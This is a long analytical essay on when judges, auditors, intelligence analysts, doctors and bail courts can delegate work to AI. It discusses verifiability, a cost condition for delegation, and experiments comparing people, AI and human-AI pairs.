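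Too much doubt about AI can also be harmful. In *Man Versus Machine*, a 2022 experiment, Benjamin Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex accounting estimate. They told some auditors that the evidence came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who were told it came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure, especially when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

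The experiment compared reactions to a described source and did not test the accuracy of any particular AI model. It also predates the widespread use of language models in audit firms, and the FRC's 2026 guidance focuses more on the opposite error of trusting AI too much (automation bias). But the result shows why telling auditors to be sceptical of AI is incomplete advice. An auditor who discounts the firm's own evidence ends up closer to the figure preferred by the client's managers, whose claims the auditor is supposed to question.

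### What an intelligence analyst must tell the reader

US intelligence agencies regulate the finished assessment more closely than the steps that lead to it. Their standards for analysis are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express and explain uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments.

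The directive defines words about probability by numerical ranges. "Likely", for example, means a 55 to 80 per cent chance. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, which depends on the strength of the evidence, but they must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst can think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant.

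An analyst who reads two reports that trucks have left an army base might conclude that the unit is preparing to move. The directive requires the assessment to present the departure as reported information and the preparation as the analyst's judgment. An AI summary that reads "two sources report the unit is preparing to move" presents the judgment as evidence. It may also hide that both reports came from the same informant, in which case the second adds little support.

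The directive predates today's AI assistants and does not assign particular tasks to people or software. An agency could let an assistant search the reporting and draft the text, but the assessment would still have to meet the same standards, which requires someone to know where each statement came from. An analyst who works only from the summary about the trucks cannot describe the sources accurately, even if they word the probabilities carefully.

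Analysts already depend on other people for much of this knowledge, because they seldom meet the informants. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies asserted that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all their information on the laboratories had come from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence handled him and passed on reports of what he said. American analysts could review those reports, but careful reading could not replace access to him. An AI summary of such reports would put the analyst one step further from the informant.

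### Supervising a trainee and checking an AI note

Hospitals let trainee doctors take histories, examine patients and propose diagnoses, and vary the supervision by trainee and task. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US training programmes, recognises several levels of supervision. A supervisor may be present with the trainee and patient, be immediately available to help, or review the care afterwards and give feedback.

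Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, sets a more concrete test in its payment rules. It generally pays a teaching physician for a trainee's service only if the physician was present for the key portion. An exception lets physicians in some primary-care clinics stay out of the room during simpler visits, but they must still review the patient's history, examination, diagnosis and tests with the trainee during the visit or immediately after it.

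A supervising doctor can ask a trainee why a patient's pain seemed to come from the gallbladder, and can examine the patient again. A judge or audit partner often lacks these checks. Over months, the doctor also learns which trainees miss things and can supervise them more closely. An AI assistant may be consistent enough for a hospital to learn its weaknesses too, but a software update can change them overnight.

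How well a doctor can check an AI's output depends on whether the doctor saw the original material. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor took part in the conversation and so may notice a wrong dose or an invented symptom, at least if they read the draft soon afterwards. A summary of ten years of records is harder to check. If it leaves out a reaction to an antibiotic in 2019, a doctor who has never met the patient can find the omission only by reading the records or asking the patient.

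In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance saying it expects clinicians to review the output of ambient scribes, which draft notes from consultations, before anyone acts on it. The guidance also said that products that use generative AI to summarise are likely to qualify as medical devices, which would put them under stricter rules than simple transcription. The regulatory line therefore falls within note preparation, between recording what people said and selecting what matters.

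### Laws that reserve a medical decision

Some US states have gone further for one kind of medical decision, whether a treatment is medically necessary. Health insurers often review this before agreeing to pay. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

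The act also requires that person to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Morgan* that the official who decides must consider the evidence. Insurers may still use AI in the review process, subject to conditions. For instance, the tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

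The ban on AI decisions lists denials, delays and changes, all of which can leave a patient without the treatment their doctor requested, but it does not mention approvals. Legislators could defend this difference by arguing that a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal may harm someone's health. A tribunal could apply similar reasoning to the schoolteacher's protection claim, since wrongly sending her home could be far worse than wrongly letting her stay. But under the court rules, only the judge may grant or refuse her claim.

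A 2025 Arizona law is more explicit about how the reviewer should work. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A medical director who approved a list of AI-recommended denials without opening the files would break that rule, despite having formally made every decision. Proving the violation would require evidence of what the director read.

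### Rereading, sampling and review

Each profession's rules depend on how much evidence there is and whether the expert can get to it. A judge can usually read the whole case file, and a doctor can often go back to the patient. An audit partner cannot inspect millions of transactions, so auditors test samples and the partner reviews the important judgments. An intelligence analyst may have no access to the informant and so must tell the reader how strong the sourcing is.

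They also reflect whom a mistake would harm. An auditor gives one opinion on the accounts as a whole, and a missed contract may not matter if the resulting error is small or another test reveals it. The FRC's hypothetical firm can therefore reasonably measure how often a tool fails and decide what rate it can tolerate. A tribunal using the same method might find that a search tool retrieved 98% of the relevant passages in past claims, and so let judges stop opening the country reports. But the tool's accuracy in other people's appeals would not help the teacher whose case depended on a missed paragraph in the ninth report.

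## Delegating what a person can check

The rules for courts, auditors and doctors mostly divide subtasks into preparation and judgment. A rival view is that delegation should depend on whether someone can check the result. Under this view, a judge may delegate any subtask, even part of the evaluation, if checking the answer takes less effort than producing it, but must keep any subtask whose result nobody can check, even if it looks clerical.

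This test avoids the argument over whether summarising evidence counts as preparation or judgment. It also adapts to new technology. If a tool links every sentence of a summary to a page of the transcript, the judge can check the summary more easily and so delegate more.

Many supporters of delegating what a person can check study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If such systems outperform people at most tasks, reserving for people only the tasks they do better would leave them very little to do. People may still be able to check the systems' work, since a mathematician can often follow a proof they could never have found.

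### Splitting work until each piece is checkable

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, February 2026) sets out a detailed version of the view. It defines verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to validate a task's outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easy to validate. Open-ended research is hard to validate, so delegating it requires either a highly trusted assistant or expensive oversight.

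Their central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that a person or system must have a precise way to verify a task's outcome before delegating it. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator must split the task further until they can check each piece.

In the schoolteacher's case, the judge could not easily check an assistant's claim that her account is consistent. The judge could instead ask for every date the schoolteacher gives for her first arrest, with page numbers. The assistant should return March on page 14 and May on page 61, which the judge can confirm in two minutes. Confirming that there is no third date is harder. Searching the transcript for the names of months would help, but it would miss a date given as "just after the school holidays".

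If the person delegating cannot check the work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest other methods, including a trusted third party, agreement among several AI agents, and cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly. Such a proof could show that the tribunal's approved software had processed the transcript, but not that the summary was fair. The paper proposes a design but does not test it.

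An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that splitting a task can leave out the question that matters. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, broke each question into an average of nine subtasks. It referred the 20% it was least sure about to people recruited online and answered the rest. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. Accuracy did not improve on any of three sets of questions about detecting deception.

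The model had split the deception tasks by topic. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. There were few questions, but the same could happen with a credibility judgment. A judge might receive a correct list of dates, places and names and still have to decide whether the teacher is telling the truth.

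### The FDA's independent-review rule

US law applies a version of the verifiability test to medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, issued its current interpretation on 29 January 2026, replacing a version published three weeks earlier. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

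- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Hospitals may still use software that fails one of these conditions, but it remains a device and generally comes under FDA oversight.

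To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines behind them, shows how the patient meets the criteria, and indicates whether the record lacks any expected information. That last check would reveal an empty allergy field, but not an antibiotic reaction that the software missed in an old letter.

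The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review the output of software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have time and automation bias increases under urgency. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from smoking history, blood pressure and similar information, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts a problem in the next 24 hours.

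According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the current guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to review, not on whether a particular doctor reviews anything. Verifiability isn't the only criterion, since software that analyses scans remains a device even if a radiologist can look at the same scan.

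Regulators have not settled how to treat generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, was open for comment until 19 October 2026. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. If the providers are right, clinicians' own checks cannot be the main safeguard.

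### When checking is worth the cost

Checking takes time and does not catch everything. A simple condition takes both facts into account. Delegation is worthwhile when

a + v + (1 − d)·p·L < s + q·L

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the cost of running the assistant.
- v is the cost of checking its work.
- p is the probability that the work contains a material error.
- d is the share of those errors that checking catches.
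- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- s is the cost of doing the task oneself.
- q is the probability of making a material error oneself.

The left side is the expected cost of delegating, and the right side is the expected cost of doing the work in person.

Suppose the judge needs a chronology of the teacher's 80-page transcript. The following numbers are invented. The assistant takes 5 minutes to run and its chronology takes 25 minutes to check, while the judge would need 120 minutes to prepare one. The assistant makes a material error in 10% of chronologies and the judge in 3%. An uncaught error counts as 3,000 lost minutes, a rough stand-in for the harm it does.

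| Arrangement | Time spent | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prepares the chronology | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Assistant errs in 10% of cases, checking catches 90% of errors | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Assistant errs in 10% of cases, checking catches 10% of errors | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Assistant errs in 2% of cases, checking catches 10% of errors | 30 | 54 | 84 |

If the assistant mostly misstates dates, checking might catch 90% of its errors, because the judge can compare each date with the cited page. Checking might catch only 10% if the assistant mostly omits events, because an omitted event has no entry in the chronology to look up. With an assistant that errs in 10% of cases, delegation is worthwhile only if checking catches more than 40% of the errors. The realistic figures depend on measured omission rates and on how often professionals actually check, which later sections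 cover.

If the assistant errs in only 2% of cases, delegation saves time even with weak checking. Skipping the weak check would save more, because it takes 25 minutes and prevents an expected loss of only 6. Accepting the chronology unchecked would reduce the total from 84 minutes to 65. This is a problem for people who would delegate only what they can check, because the condition for delegating can be met even when nobody checks the work. But someone has to establish the 2% figure before the judge uses the tool, by checking many of the assistant's chronologies against full transcripts.

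High stakes alone are not a reason against delegation. As the stakes, L, grow, the minutes spent matter less, and the condition for delegating approaches (1 − d)·p < q. The judge should then delegate if the errors that survive checking are rarer than the judge's own.

In England, judges must read the underlying documents even if they have a summary, so checking would take about 120 minutes instead of 25. If that check caught 90% of the assistant's errors, the total for delegation would be 155 minutes, still less than 210. The judge would save no time but would make fewer errors, because both the assistant and the judge would have read the transcript.

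People may also underestimate v and overestimate d. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a framework for teams that combine people and AI. It argues that these teams plan for the seconds it takes to generate a report but forget the hours it takes to validate it. Checking needs the same expertise as the original work, so it falls to the skilled people whose time the organisation hoped to save. The paper also argues that people scrutinise AI output less when it is polished, even though it then needs more scrutiny. The framework has not been tested in the field.

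### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The share of errors that people catch may depend on what the assistant shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences from AI-written answers were accurate. The assistant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, given extra training in fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

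The full test contained 1,918 sentences that trained fact-checkers had already labelled. The assistant judged 87.7% of them correctly, and unaided participants judged 75.1% correctly. The researchers then focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, and people did better.

The study compared ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group had no help. Others saw search results, search results with selected quotations, the verdict alone, or combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Another saw two complete arguments for opposite verdicts, which the researchers called a debate.

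| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% correct | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45%, inferred from the other figures |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

In this round, search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped people when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, but much worse than unaided participants when it was wrong.

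The advantage depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, showing everything would produce more correct answers than showing only the evidence once the assistant was right about three-quarters of the time. A hospital with a very accurate tool might therefore prefer to show the verdict and accept that doctors will catch fewer of its rare mistakes.

Every form of help made participants slower, and reading the evidence took much longer than working without help. A bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following the assistant's wrong verdicts. A judge who receives quotations and no conclusion may check better but is unlikely to save much time.

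The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided participants judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Adding the reasoning, verdict and confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. These participants were still not professional fact-checkers, but the result suggests that help designed for novices may not help experienced judges or doctors.

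### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a similar approach, which he called evaluative AI. The person considers several hypotheses, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one without recommending any. Jain and colleagues see their result as consistent with his proposal.

In the teacher's case, the hypotheses might be that she is telling the truth, that the police detained her but she has confused the dates, or that she invented the arrests. An assistant could list the two dates, the doctor's letter and the paragraph about bribes, and explain how each bears on the three hypotheses. The judge would still weigh the evidence, and would see what supports the hypotheses they were inclined to reject.

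Later experiments have tested parts of this idea, with mixed results. In the DeepMind study, the debate gave people a case for each side, which neither misled nor helped them. The researchers note that they had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, and that participants had twice as much text to read as in the next longest format. The group that did best saw quotations without arguments, which is less than Miller's assistant would provide.

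Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for questions on which the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had answered wrongly, the rise of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. People tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

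Neither study let people propose their own hypotheses and ask for evidence on them, which is central to Miller's proposal. But the second study suggests that offering alternatives is not enough if people can tell which one the model prefers. Withholding the recommendation also cannot reveal evidence the assistant failed to find. If the assistant never retrieves the paragraph about bribes, the judge will see a balanced list without that paragraph.

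### Judgments without an answer key

The main objection to the verifiability test is that evaluation often has no correct answer to check against. A person can check whether a date appears on page 61, but no document records whether the danger to the teacher is serious enough to justify protection. Two careful judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about that. Nobody can then say what would count as an error, so p, d and q in the cost condition lose their meaning.

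Researchers who favour checking concede much of this. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about subjective work even when they have precise criteria, and they expect highly subjective tasks to need a person to specify the values. Jain and colleagues argue that on questions of human preference, people are more accurate than AI by definition. This argument is weaker in a tribunal, because the judge applies the law and a higher court can find that the judge got it wrong.

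One reply is that the test still applies when nobody can check an evaluation, because a person should then do the evaluation. This is roughly the division that courts already use. Under the test, a person would also have to write any summary whose omissions nobody could detect, which is stricter than some court rules.

Supporters can also reply that people often check reasons when they cannot check a conclusion. A judge can confirm that a draft quotes the evidence correctly, applies the right legal test and answers each of the teacher's arguments. Higher courts review human judges in much the same way. But two drafts with opposite results could both pass these checks, so a judge who checked only one might approve a conclusion they would not have reached alone.

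Tomašev and colleagues propose panels of human experts or AI agents for disputes about subjective work. A panel can settle a dispute, but agreement among its members does not prove that the answer is right.

The objection is weaker where later events show whether a judgment was right. A biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, a customer may pay a debt that the auditor doubted, and an attack may happen as an analyst predicted. Hospitals, audit firms and intelligence agencies can use such outcomes to estimate how often people and AI assistants are wrong. But a tribunal that sends the teacher home may never learn what happened to her, and if it lets her stay, nobody can observe what would have happened if she had returned.

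## Delegating whatever AI does better, case by case

Some researchers would assign tasks by measured error rates, reserving none for people on principle. They think an institution should measure how often the person, the AI and the two working together make errors, then assign the work to whichever makes the fewest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the idea to research teams, which it says should determine "which component has the greater demonstrated competence for each task" and when to accept an AI recommendation automatically.

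The argument for this view is that it would protect people from harm caused by avoidable mistakes. If doctors miss more tumours than an AI system does, some patients will die because of a rule that reserves diagnosis for doctors. High stakes strengthen the argument, as the cost condition for delegation implies.

People who hold this view often prefer to divide the work by case rather than by function. An AI system that is worse than doctors on average may still be better on the half of scans it classifies with near certainty, and a rule that treats every scan alike cannot use that advantage. Dividing by case also frees doctors from some cases entirely and spares them from combining an AI's opinion with their own, which experiments show is surprisingly difficult.

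### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose results first appeared in 2023. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, not a language model, and gave the probability that a patient had each of several conditions.

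Radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

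The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet showing radiologists its predictions made them about 4% slower and did not improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved radiologists' answers when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, but worsened them when the predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

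Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the information correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's evidence added to their own. The radiologists' estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8.

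The damage came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when both had examined the same image. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made anyone less accurate, since a radiologist who moves too little still moves in the right direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI, having analysed the same shadow, puts it at 20%. The radiologist may raise the estimate because 20% is above the usual 10%. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should probably fall. In the experiment, when the AI put the chance between 20% and 60%, seeing its prediction raised radiologists' average estimates, although correct updating would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues,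 2026) builds a general theory on the same mistake, in which the overlap between the person's information and the AI's helps determine whether advice improves or impairs the decision.

The researchers then calculated the best way to assign each X-ray, given the AI's prediction. Most went to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Even where the AI's advice helped radiologists, the AI alone did better, and the advice saved no reading time. For one lung condition, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saved about $4.90 of the roughly $10 cost of each reading.

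The study did not test this policy in a hospital, and radiologists who knew they received only the hard cases might read them differently. The radiologists' advantage came partly from clinical histories, which the 2019 classifier could not use. Current language models can read such notes, so a hospital that adopted the split would have to repeat the comparison with each new system.

### Letting AI decide only when it is confident

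In a follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) directly tested dividing cases between people and AI. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

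If a calibrated AI puts the probability that a claim is true at x, following it gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate and then decided for themselves. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from following the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

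In the second stage, 2,000 new participants worked under several arrangements.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI worked better than either full automation or letting people decide every case with the AI's help. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest made no significant difference. These participants gave the AI roughly the right weight but trusted their own knowledge too much, whereas the radiologists had mainly given the AI too little weight.

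The August 2026 version of the paper recalculates the split for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone matches the database on 86.4% of statements. The best policy sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and improves on Sol alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024, and they concern lay people checking facts. Professionals might improve accuracy more.

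### How many radiologists should read a mammogram

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening with real patients. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used Transpara 1.7.0 and enrolled almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

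ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts earlier analyses in which the AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Some small cancers might never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always better. Interval cancers are a more informative measure. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last screen.

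Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final figures.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

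The trial showed that the AI arrangement was not materially worse on interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so they don't establish a reduction. The improvement in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant.

The MASAI trial supports a cautious form of case-by-case delegation. The AI sorted the scans to allocate radiologists' attention, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read some of them. It also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the AI's marks on the images.

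### When a pair does better than its better half

Radiology might be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

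One research team's results on two tasks illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate language models, but newer ones have found similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

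One finding favours a split by function: pairs did better when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by taking different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new association is stronger but still exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding also compares divided work with undivided work, not a split by function with a split by case.

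### Doctors with language models

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Nobody tested why access made so little difference, but the doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

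Later trials show larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI made separate diagnoses, and a custom GPT system then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on three cases, and about half of the students used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

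| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, custom GPT | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 90% |
| Rheumatology students, GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Lower than students with the model |

The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. In the clinicians' trial, the difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone was not statistically significant. The students are an exception to the usual pattern because they started far behind the model but finished ahead of it.

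Choosing treatment may also differ from diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised patient management scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

Current models have widened the gap between AI and unaided doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared them on 150 primary-care cases. For choosing tests and examinations, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT 80.5, Google's Gemini 72.1 and doctors 66.9. For initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6 and doctors 61.2. Overall, 4.7% of Opus's answers were rated poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of the doctors'. Gemini's figure was 14.0%, closer to the doctors' than to Opus's, so the choice of model matters to anyone assigning work by accuracy. The comparison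 does not show how doctors would have done with the models' help.

There is still a case for using both doctors and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and language models from 2024 or earlier. Groups that mixed doctors and AI were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The researchers pooled the answers, so no doctor had to decide how much to trust the AI. A hospital could therefore benefit from getting both opinions on a difficult case, provided it collects them separately and combines them by a tested rule. This would take more of doctors' time than sending the case to only one of them.

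### Judges with and without risk scores

American courts have used statistical risk scores for years to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most are simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, combines nine factors into a score and is far simpler than a language model.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research comparing human and algorithmic decisions. In the best-known comparison, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated its decisions. Its decisions could have reduced crime, mainly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge.

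A model that only predicted what the judges would do made better decisions than they did. It learned their general habits without their variation from one case to the next, which suggests that much of that variation was error.

Other comparisons are less favourable to algorithms. A 2025 study found that the Public Safety Assessment was wrong more often than unaided judges and recommended needlessly harsh conditions. Using the same data as Kleinberg, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions with an algorithm's improved outcomes, but the benefit of replacing every judge's decisions depended on how one weighed the different kinds of error.

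Little of the simulated gain has appeared in actual courts. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongful release and needless restriction did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

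Supporters of delegating case by case can cite this as another example of people failing to use advice well. But a 2025 study of 62 judges found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode its score, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances that the score did not include. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A court that assigned cases strictly by accuracy would therefore have to compare each judge's accuracy with the score's, and might have to stop some judges from overruling it.

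### Decisions without a known right answer

All of these comparisons need a standard of correctness, which is often less reliable than it looks. The radiology experiment measured agreement with five specialists, so an AI that found something all five had missed would have scored lower. Such flaws matter more as AI improves. The fact-checking researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and attributed 12 of the disagreements to wrong or ambiguous labels.

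In bail cases, if a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and those defendants' outcomes can be observed. This method can't show what defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed would have done. Breast cancer screening has less of this problem, because a cancer that the readers missed may appear later.

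Even with perfect records, a person or institution must decide how bad each kind of error is before "whichever errs least" has any meaning. Suppose two hypothetical systems each screen 1,000 people. The first misses 2 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while the second misses 4 and raises 2. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the second system does less harm (10 points against 14, counting each false alarm as one point). If a miss is ten times as bad, the first does less harm (30 points against 42).

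It is even harder to tell whether AI does better at sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail partly because the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentence also reflects deterrence and what the offender deserves, and no later event reveals the correct number of years. Choosing the goals of medical treatment raises a similar problem. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer six good months to twelve bad ones, and even a perfect prediction of survival cannot show that this choice is wrong.

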